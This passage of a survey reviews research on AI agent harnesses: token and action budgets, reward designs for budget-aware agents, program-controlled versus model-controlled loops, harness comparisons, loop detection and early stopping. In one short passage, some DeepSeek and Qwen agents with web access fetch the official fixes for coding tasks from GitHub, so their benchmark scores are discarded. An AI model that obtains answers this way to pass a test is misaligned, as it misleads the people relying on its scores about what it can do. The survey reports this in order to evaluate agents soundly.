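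A more elaborate version, BATS, also plans its searches, checks its answers and starts again if one fails. With a limit of 100, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. Part of this gain comes from making new attempts until the budget runs out and then choosing the best answer. When BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its check, it scored 18.7%.

### Six problems under one budget

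An agent with several jobs also has to decide how to divide its budget among them. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with contests of six problems each, 50 in mathematics, 50 in competitive programming and 50 in abstract reasoning. Every contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, based on how much three reference models wrote when solving them.

The models took each contest both without tools, under a limit on output tokens, and as agents with a command line, under a limit on actions. Running or compiling code used one action, while thinking and writing down answers used none. The agents could see how many actions they had left but not whether their answers were correct. After the last action, the harness blocked further computation but still let them record answers. Wang and colleagues set the budgets at 20% and 80% of what each model used without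 a limit.

To judge how well the models divided the budget, the researchers ran each problem alone five times at each of five budget levels: 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the model's natural use for a whole contest. They then calculated an "oracle" allocation, which assigns each problem a level or skips it to get the highest expected number of correct answers within the shared budget. A 20% budget could cover, for example, four problems at the 5% level, two at 10% or one at 20%. Six options for each of six problems make 46,656 combinations, so a computer can check them all.

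The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons (six models, two settings, two budgets and three subjects) and tied in the other. The table shows the average number of programming problems, out of six, that the agents with a command line solved.

| Model | Agent, 20% | Oracle, 20% | Agent, 80% | Oracle, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
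| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

Agents missed some of the problems that the oracle chose. With a budget of 20% of natural use, the most common cause for four of the six models was that the agent had used its budget on other problems. This accounted for 42% of GLM-5.2's misses and 95% of Hy-3's, with the other two models in between. At 80%, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses and 55% of GPT-5.5's. At both levels, Qwen3.7-Max missed problems mostly because it started them too late.

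The failures at 20% are less surprising given that the budgets ranged from one to eight actions for six problems. An agent with two actions can't run code for more than two problems, so it will nearly always have "spent elsewhere" the actions a third problem needed. But an action limit doesn't always restrict the work much. Claude Opus 4.8 had a single action for each mathematics contest and still solved 4.46 of the six problems, presumably because it worked most of them out in text.

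The clearest sign that models divided their tokens poorly comes from the tests without tools. Every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, although the problems were in random order. At the 20% budget, models spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would be 17%. They seem to have worked through the list in order until they ran out of tokens.

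### Why the oracle is too generous a standard

The oracle starts with information about which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each will take. An agent has to use part of its budget to find this out, so even a perfect planner would usually score below the oracle.

The oracle also benefits from luck in the single-problem runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at every budget level. With five runs per level, some levels will have three or four successes by chance. An oracle whose budget allowed any level would pick the one with the most successes, and on average that level would have a success rate of about 75%, even though the model's true rate is still 50%.

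Other features of the method put the oracle at a disadvantage. It can choose only among five fixed levels, and the whole level counts as used even if the successful runs used less. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a diagnostic, not a score the model could have reached.

Their second comparison, an equal split of the budget, has a similar flaw. It counts a problem as solved if any of its 25 single runs succeeded using no more than a sixth of the budget. At 80% without tools, the equal split beat four of the six models according to the results section, or three according to the abstract. Since one such success in 25 runs is enough, this doesn't show that those models would do better if they divided their budgets equally.

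Wang and colleagues tested this directly by rerunning three models at the 20% budget under two rules. The first required an action on every problem before a second action on any, and a stricter version also limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer. Both rules helped every model in programming, and the first raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2.60 to 4.10 problems, so at least part of the gap in programming can be recovered without hindsight. Results in the other subjects were mixed, and Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48 in abstract reasoning. Compiling and testing a program gives an agent useful information about whether to continue, whereas one quick look at an abstract puzzle may use up an action and reveal little.

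### Training agents to keep to a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues changed the model instead of the harness. They trained two small open models, Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where agents write Python code to operate simulated apps. Each training run had a budget drawn at random from six values, and the harness reported the remaining budget after every turn. They trained separate versions for budgets of steps, app calls, and written tokens.

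They compared ten ways of including the budget in the reward. Three of them give these rewards:

| Result of the run | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, 20% over budget | 0 | −1 | 0.80 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, 20% over budget | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |

Before training, the models were told their budgets but used them badly. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model succeeded within budget on only 37% of tasks, and the smaller one on 19%. Training with the better rewards raised both success within budget and the share of runs that stayed within budget. It also led to higher task success than ordinary training, even when budgets were ignored. The improvement carried over to budgets not used in training, harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

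The trained agents also adapted their methods to the budget. When trained with the better rewards, the larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step if it had 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 if it had 32. When trained on success alone, it made around one call per step at any budget.

Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but its success rate was on average 6.0 points below the best method at each budget. The average gap was 3.3 points for Gate, 2.9 for a mixed penalty called Dual, and 7.6 for ending training runs at the limit. Gate instead lets a run continue past the limit and then gives it no reward, so the model also learns from the overspending.

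The ranking of the leading rewards is uncertain because most comparisons used one training run each. When the researchers retrained with one of the weaker rewards, results at some budgets differed by about ten points between runs. No version always kept to its budget, so the harness must still enforce any strict limit.

### Success as a function of budget

An agent may fail a run because it can't do the task or because it ran out of budget. To tell these apart, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plotted success against the number of tokens used. The researchers, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released up to March 2026, far more tokens than usual. They ran each task five times under each of two conditions, and summarized the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.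 They counted a run as a success at any budget large enough to reach its first correct answer, and as a failure at smaller budgets.

The table shows the average gain from extending the largest budget in common use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
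| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain from a larger budget depends on the starting budget. Published budgets for Terminal-Bench range from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and the small gain in the table is measured from the highest. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, stresses that scores were still rising at ten times the usual budget, which holds only if the usual budget is near the low end of that range.

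Part of the gain also comes from extra guesses. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run and needed only one to be correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points without it. Someone who has to pick one answer without knowing which is right would gain less.

These curves come from runs that had the full budget. *OfficeTown* (2026), which presents similar curves, points out that they don't come from reruns stopped at each limit. An agent told it had only a million tokens might hurry, and could do better or worse than the curve suggests.

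Budgets have an especially large effect on long tasks. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend in horizons over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

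More tokens don't help every agent, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model typically used its whole token allowance on tasks it failed, but a much larger allowance barely improved its results on a set of hacking challenges. Another model's failed attempts ended long before the limit. A lower limit would save money on the first model's failures but barely change the cost of the second's.

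Accounting for budgets can also change the result of a comparison between agents. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared web agents that learn from earlier tasks with a plain agent. The learning agents had 10 steps per task but spent many extra tokens managing their memories. When the plain agent got 15 steps, it had the best average success with all three models tested and used the fewest tokens with two of them.

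Agents with nearly equal scores may also differ greatly in cost. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest best-of-three score, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50.

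## What the program decides and what the model decides

A harness controls more than the budget. Developers can even write the order of the steps into the harness, so that the model never chooses what to do next.

### A harness as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures that run a model on a task. C builds the context, U updates the state, and T stops the run:

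```
while T(s) = 0:
    c = C(s)          # build the context from the state
    a ~ model(c)      # sample an output from the model
    s = U(s, a)       # execute the output and update the state
```

The state s includes the history, the files, any plan, the remaining budget and the condition of whatever the agent is working on. In the airline run described earlier, C combined the policy, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. U searched for flights, changed the database and added each result to the history. If a harness checks outputs or summarizes old messages, those steps are also part of U.

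The model receives information about the state only through c, so the same model can behave differently in two harnesses. Harnesses also differ in how much the output a determines. Depending on the harness, the model may name any tool with any arguments, pick one option from a short list, or write a paragraph that the program inserts in a fixed place.

### Three designs for one task

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, use the example of fetching eight web pages, summarizing each one and writing a report. A fixed pipeline does this with an ordinary loop:

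```
for page in pages:
    text = fetch(page)
    summaries.add(model("Summarize this", text))     # MODEL
report = model("Write a report", summaries)          # MODEL
```

The program calls the model nine times, and the model never chooses a step. Each summary call contains only one page.

In a state machine, the program defines the stages and the permitted moves between them. After each summary, the model might choose between going to the next page and opening a link on the current one. The program offers "write the report" only when all eight summaries exist. The model can therefore respond to what it finds but can't skip a page.

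In a model-driven loop, the model receives the eight addresses and a set of tools and decides everything else. It may detect that two pages are duplicates, or look for a ninth source. It may also fetch the first page twice, omit the fifth, or write the report too early.

### The case for control in code

Qi and colleagues argue that iteration, branching and stopping belong in the program. These operations have one correct execution, and programming languages carry them out exactly. A model samples each decision from a probability distribution, so each one has some chance of being wrong. The eight-page task takes about 17 decisions (eight fetches, eight summaries and a report). By the independent-step formula from earlier, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes the whole sequence correctly 84% of the time. Better models and prompts raise that figure, but they can't guarantee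 that the loop runs eight times. A program can also enforce a rule such as running a check before saving a file, whereas a model may not follow that rule when it's given in a prompt.

They also argue that the model needs less context when a program directs the work. A model directing the work needs the history to tell how far it has got. A program keeps track of progress itself, so each call to the model can contain only what that call needs. In Qi and colleagues' design, each completed subtask leaves only a summary for the function that called it, so the context grows with how deeply the subtasks are nested instead of with the number of steps.

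On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, their agent solved 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. The two agents differ in much more than whether the program or the model controls the loop, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of that difference.

A `for` loop guarantees that there are eight summaries, but not that they are accurate. Models may also rarely make the errors that such code prevents. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank with four open models and 156 cases. In the pipeline, the program ran the identity, account and screening checks and then asked the model which actions to take. In the tool loop, the model ran the checks itself, one call at a time. Huyut preregistered the prediction that the tool loop would more often break rules about order,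 such as the rule that a customer's identity must be verified before anything is disclosed. In the 144 pairs of runs that tested such rules, neither design broke one.

Overall, the pipeline handled 90.5% of cases correctly and the loop 88.8%. Many of the failures in both came from date arithmetic, such as working out whether a customer was still within a 14-day withdrawal period. None of the harnesses did this calculation in code, which would presumably have prevented those failures. This supports having the program do exact calculations, but it isn't evidence that the program should also decide the order of the steps.

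### The case for leaving choices to the model

A program can follow only the branches that someone wrote. In the airline run, the customer rejected both direct flights, and the model then searched for flights with one stop. A developer could have foreseen that, but not every request a customer might make. In debugging, the file worth reading next depends on what the last test printed. Listing every possible branch would amount to solving the problem in advance.

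Qi and colleagues concede that model-driven control may suit exploratory tasks with no known structure. For an open-ended job such as looking for security flaws in software, they propose a bounded loop, in which the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model chooses each step. Many ordinary coding agents already work this way, so the practical disagreement is about how much of a task's structure developers know beforehand.

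### Changing only who is in control

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, compared fixed control with model control on work with a clear structure. Three models translated programs from COBOL, an old language still common in banks and governments, into Python. The models, prompts, tools and programs were the same in both conditions. Under fixed control, the harness applied the new code, validated it and ran the tests in a set order, with a limited number of retries. Under model control, the model chose the tools, the order, the retries and when to stop.

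The table gives percentages. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the translation gave the same output as the original. The success rate is the share of runs that passed every test. The worst case is the 5th percentile of accuracy over repeated runs of the same program.

| Model | Control | Accuracy | Success rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 96.6 | 90.2 | 95.9 |
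| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 96.9 | 91.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed | 96.1 | 87.2 | 95.1 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8 | 90.6 | 94.1 |

With fixed control, all three models had slightly better accuracy and worst-case results, but their success rates were 1.6 to 3.4 points lower. The abstract includes the first two results but omits the lower success rates, which would probably matter most to someone who needs a working translation.

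These results are compatible because the failed translations were less accurate under model control. If every successful run matched the original on all tests, the table implies that failed translations matched on 43% to 56% of tests under model control, compared with 65% to 70% under fixed control. A model that chooses its own retries may keep repairing a nearly correct program until it passes, which would leave mostly badly broken programs among the failures. That can't be the whole explanation, because repairs alone would have raised the average accuracy, which fell slightly.

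The evidence for steadier results is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy was clearly smaller under fixed control only for Grok. Lwin and Kumar don't state how often they ran each program and give no confidence intervals, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. The difference in token use is much larger. For the more complex groups of programs, model control often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while fixed control used about 400,000 to 700,000. In the group that tests reading and writing files in sequence, a successful translation cost over $140 under model control and about $40 under fixed control.

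COBOL translation suits a pipeline unusually well, because the stages are known and tests can check the result. Lwin and Kumar expect less benefit where validation is weak, and they say model control may still be better for exploratory work or incomplete specifications.

### Added structure that helped, and some that didn't

The pipeline can also be built automatically. In *FLOWSCOUT*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) built workflows from records of earlier tasks, then tried out changes and kept the version that scored best. They ran the resulting workflows ten times on 50 requests in each of four areas: finance, sports, travel and weather. Relative to the average score, results varied 62% less between runs than those of a model-driven loop, and 28% less than those of AFlow, another automatic method, whose workflows contain only model calls.

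Part of this improvement comes from the measure, which divides the standard deviation by the average score. FlowScout's higher average (0.74 against the loop's 0.63) would by itself lower the result by about 15%. FlowScout also learned from records of correct tool sequences that the loop never received. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, carried out the tasks and probably needed more guidance than current models do. The workflows took at least 24% longer to run than either alternative, so a fixed structure doesn't always save resources.

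Extra structure can also add cost without any visible benefit. Mittal (2026), in *ChromaFlow*, expanded the planning and recovery steps of an agent that answers GAIA questions. On the 53 questions at the easiest level, correct answers fell from 29 to 27, while error traces in the logs rose from 62 to 141 and the estimated cost rose from $197 to $232. Six answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Each version was run only once, and a rerun could easily produce a change of that size, so the added steps may not have lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that they raised it.

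### Swapping the whole harness

Most users choose a complete product instead of designing a control loop. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026). One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and never summarizes the history. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add long instructions, automatic summaries, and tools for reading and editing files.

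Liu and Han also reran unchanged combinations to compare the effect of a swap with that of a rerun. They divided the usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified into the 45 that experts had rated hardest and the other 447. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the larger set. The table gives the percentage solved on the larger set, with two numbers where there were two runs. The row for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the 391 tasks that it completed in all three harnesses.

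| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

Rerunning the agent changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did swapping the harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. The agents also edited much the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun. When exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs, the one that solved it in the first run was no more likely than chance to solve it in the second.

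A harness can affect the score even if switching to it changes no more outcomes than rerunning the old one. Suppose a rerun turns 6.5% of tasks from failure to success and 6.5% from success to failure. A new harness that turned 9% to success and 4% to failure would change as many outcomes but raise the score by 5 points. The direct comparisons of scores on the larger set are therefore stronger evidence. Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses with the same model. Averaged over the four models, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and a difference above 2 points was unlikely.

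The rerun also showed that a single run can give a misleading difference between harnesses. In the first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores with its best and worst harnesses differed by 0.2 points. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, which was statistically significant for that run alone. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

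Some combinations of model and harness did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. Long responses seem to be part of the reason. When the model reached its output limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and all but one of them failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, though the increase could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points in both runs on the hard tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

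Costs differed between harnesses more often than scores did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was under 10%. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. Mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps per task with mini-SWE-agent and 104 with Claude Code.

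All these results come from agents without web access. In earlier runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the official fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, while the Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded the scores and blocked the network.

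### Why other studies report larger effects

Liu and Han cite two comparisons in which the models stayed the same but scores varied between harnesses, by 23.8 points in one and 27.4 in the other. They note that almost all such figures come from single runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that ten runs of one unchanged setup can differ by up to 6 points, so variation between runs could explain many small differences between harnesses, but not these two.

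How well a harness connects to the benchmark can matter far more. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 coding tasks. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks when a minimal adapter connected the harness to the benchmark, and 71.2% with a full adapter, which takes the changes directly from the project's files. The scoring program couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches from the minimal adapter, so most of the difference was unrelated to how the agent worked on the problem.

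In the main comparison in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, all seven harnesses had a full adapter, and the figures appear to be averages over three runs. The scores still ranged from 62.9% to 73.1% with GLM 5.1 and from 38.5% to 62.8% with Qwen 3.6-flash. A lightweight harness called GenericAgent scored lowest with both models and cost much less than most of the others. Liu and Han compared three established coding products, which are probably closer in quality than the harnesses Zheng and colleagues chose. The wider range with Qwen suggests that some models depend on their harness more than others do.

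*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison in which five models answered GAIA questions, with three attempts per question, in a plain model-driven loop and in two harnesses that separate planning from action. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the second of GAIA's three levels, the planning harnesses did better by 28 points. That figure leaves out many Opus runs in those harnesses that were cut off by a software bug, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The higher figure may be too high if the bug mostly affected hard questions, while the lower one includes failures caused by other software rather than by the harnesses.

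The plain loop also had a different web tool from the planning harnesses, so the order of the steps isn't the only possible cause. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but Opus gained more from planning at this level than the smaller Claude models did. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points.

Studies can disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more, because the answer depends on which models and harnesses they include. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen models with similar coding scores and deliberately different harnesses, ranging from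 one without retries or checks to one with both. Wang and colleagues compared a wider range of models, using five models and five released harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, particular pairings of the two for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

The medical tasks also show that much of the harness effect can come from how often runs produce an answer, rather than how good the answers are. Wang and colleagues examined this on two of the four kinds of task. The share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses, but on questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Patches that the scoring program can't apply and responses cut off at a limit are similar failures, since the agent may have done much of the work without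 delivering it. A developer who compares harnesses should therefore check how many runs delivered an answer before crediting one harness with better reasoning.

### Reporting the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that models can't be compared by their scores on long tasks unless whoever reports the scores also discloses the harness. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points within the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a card with each score that describes the execution environment, tools, context, scheduling of steps and retries, logging, output checks and permissions.

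They accept two ways of comparing models. Testers can use one harness for every model, which gives a clear ranking that may not hold in other harnesses. Or they can test every model in several harnesses, which requires more testing but shows whether the ranking changes. Liu and Han would add a rerun to any comparison of harnesses, since a description of the harness can't show whether a 3-point difference would happen again.

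A useful card needs a lot of detail. For instance, OpenCode downloads its search program the first time an agent uses it, so two of its search tools fail on a machine without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program beforehand. A card that listed only "search" among the tools would not show whether this had been done.

### How training in one harness affects another

Part of a model's success in a harness may come from having trained in it. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a very small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web-page tasks. At each step, the model received a structured description of the page and picked an action from a menu. After training, they changed only how the harness presented this information, so the best action stayed the same.

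To describe the effect, they split the model's result into two parts:

```
return = ceiling − mismatch
```

The return is the reward for completing tasks, minus a penalty for departing from the untrained model's behavior. The ceiling is the highest return any model could get in that harness. The mismatch is the return this model loses through its own choices. It is proportional to the difference between the model's action probabilities and the ideal ones, summed over the steps the model takes.

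| Presentation | Mismatch | Return | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Menu shown as a list | 0.023 | 0.415 | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted | 0.148 | 0.289 | 57.1% |
| Fields in reverse order | 0.484 | −0.046 | 19.2% |

Mismatch and return add up to about 0.44 in every row because the ceiling never changed. Reversing the order of the fields was enough to make the trained model fail most of its tasks.

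A new harness can also raise the best possible return while fitting the current model less well. When Mu and colleagues let the model make two clicks in one step, the best possible return rose slightly, but the trained model did worse. After further training in the new harness, it beat both its earlier version and a copy that had received the same amount of extra training in the old one. Nine harness changes hurt a trained model at first but could in theory have led to a better agent. Seven of them raised the best possible return, and all seven produced a better agent after more training. Developers who test a new harness only with their current model may therefore reject one that would work better after retraining.

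The drop to 19.2% is probably an extreme case, since the model was tiny and had trained in only one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's runs lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. In their own tests, they found little sign of such dependence in large commercial models. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code, its maker's harness, than in the other harnesses. On the remaining tasks it did about 2 points better in Claude Code, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three.

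Smaller models can still call tools in ways that a harness doesn't accept. Wang and colleagues tested a design in which the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a second, general-purpose tool. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but kept calling them directly by name. The harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 runs on the medical calculation tasks, and the agent used three times as many tokens for the same score. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the model call a tool directly once it has found it, as Claude Code does.

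## Behaviour that the control loop does not specify

A harness's code shows which tools an agent has and when a run must end, but not that the agent will run the same search three times or stop after 11 of 81 pages. Here, "emergent behaviour" means a pattern over many steps that no rule in the harness states.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68. In one project, the program called the model again whenever the model requested a web search, with no maximum number of calls and no time limit. Hou and colleagues found this bug without running the agent, but whether the model keeps requesting searches depends on its behaviour.

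Emergent behaviour also differs from randomness because it recurs. A single odd run may be due to chance, but when Ajenifujah and colleagues repeated their factory tests, several of the failures recurred. The weakest model solved two, two and three of the six tasks in its three attempts.

### Repeating an action that gets nowhere

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. With the names shortened, the run includes these calls:

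```
find_unvisited(3, 0)   -> 3,0
    ... other work ...
find_unvisited(3, 0)   -> 3,0
find_unvisited(3, 0)   -> 3,0
    ... later ...
mark_visited(3, 0)
```

Chen, Singh and colleagues count a run as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call and gets exactly the same result. On CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. The rate was 57.3% when the harness summarized any history longer than 4,096 tokens. Summaries also raised the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 21.3% to 34.3%.

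A missing record can lead an agent to repeat a call it has already completed. The researchers sampled Qwen3-8B's next action at 300 points in its runs, with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Keeping the record isn't enough to prevent repeats, though, since the 29.0% comes from runs with the full history.

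With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so this comparison doesn't show how much harm the loops do. In a training experiment that gives better evidence, the researchers taught the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop over the repeated call. Looping fell to 6.1% of runs and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, most loops apparently wasted effort on tasks it would have failed anyway. The larger Qwen3-32B benefited more, with its success rate rising from 37.7% to 44.8%.

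A rule in the harness can block repeated tool calls without making the model propose fewer of them. When the harness refused to execute a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning, Qwen3-8B still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the rule. It took about as many steps and solved about as many tasks with the rule as without it.

Retry rules can make a loop longer. If a server fails at random half the time, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time. But if the agent doesn't have permission to write to a folder, every attempt will fail, and retrying only uses up the budget. Leaving retries to the model doesn't set a limit either, because, as Qi and colleagues point out, each retry is itself a sampled decision. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) proposes a fixed sequence in which the program allows a retry, then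 a local repair, and only then a new plan, but nobody has tested this design yet.

Limits on steps or time can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but they can also stop one before it recovers. In the server example, a harness that ended the run at the third identical search would have stopped the agent before it marked the server. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 long tasks. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached the passing score of 0.95, and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. More time would probably have let some of those 90 pass, since one model's runs lasted the full 90 minutes on average.

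### How a detector recognizes a loop

A loop detector first normalizes each call, so differences in spacing or argument order don't matter. It then compares the call and its result with earlier ones. Detectors differ in how much repetition they allow. Chen, Singh and colleagues flag a single repeat anywhere in the run, whereas OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, flags an action only after it has returned the same result four times in a row. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* ignores the results and flags three consecutive identical calls.

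Exact matching can go wrong in both directions, as these made-up cases show:

| Repeated call | Result | Exact match? | Is the agent stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an unvisited server | Same server | Yes | Yes |
| Ask whether a long build has finished | "Still running" | Yes | No, it is waiting |
| Rerun the tests after editing the code | Same failure | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Retry a forbidden command | Same error with a new timestamp | No | Yes |

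A detector can handle the third case by checking whether anything changed between the two calls. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) counts a step as a duplicate only if the agent's situation has not substantively changed. It also checks for alternation between two actions, which a detector that compares only neighboring calls would miss.

Flagging similar calls as well as identical ones may catch more runs that are going well. Chen, Singh and colleagues found that calls with slightly different arguments or the same result were more common in the tasks Qwen3-8B solved, presumably because they are part of ordinary exploration. Agents sometimes succeed even when they repeat a step exactly. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found repeated steps in 159 tasks across three benchmarks, and the agent still completed 24 of them. The paper therefore treats repetition as a reason to offer help, not as proof of failure.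 *TokenEconomizer* (2026) adds a second check. Whenever a simple rule fires, a language model reads a digest of the last 24 actions. The model is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a test that now fails for a different reason.

### Stopping before the work is done

An output without a tool call ends the run, so an agent can stop early just by reporting its progress. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a whole research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then wrote that it was ready for the next instruction, which ended the run before it had written any experiment code.

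Long, repetitive tasks also seem to trigger early stopping. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a GPT model finished 11 of 81 required pages and stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. The harness hadn't yet shortened the history, so missing history can't explain why the model stopped. On the benchmark's longest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash often gave a final answer that failed. In 83% of the failures measured, it had completed less than a quarter of the work and still had over half its allowance left.

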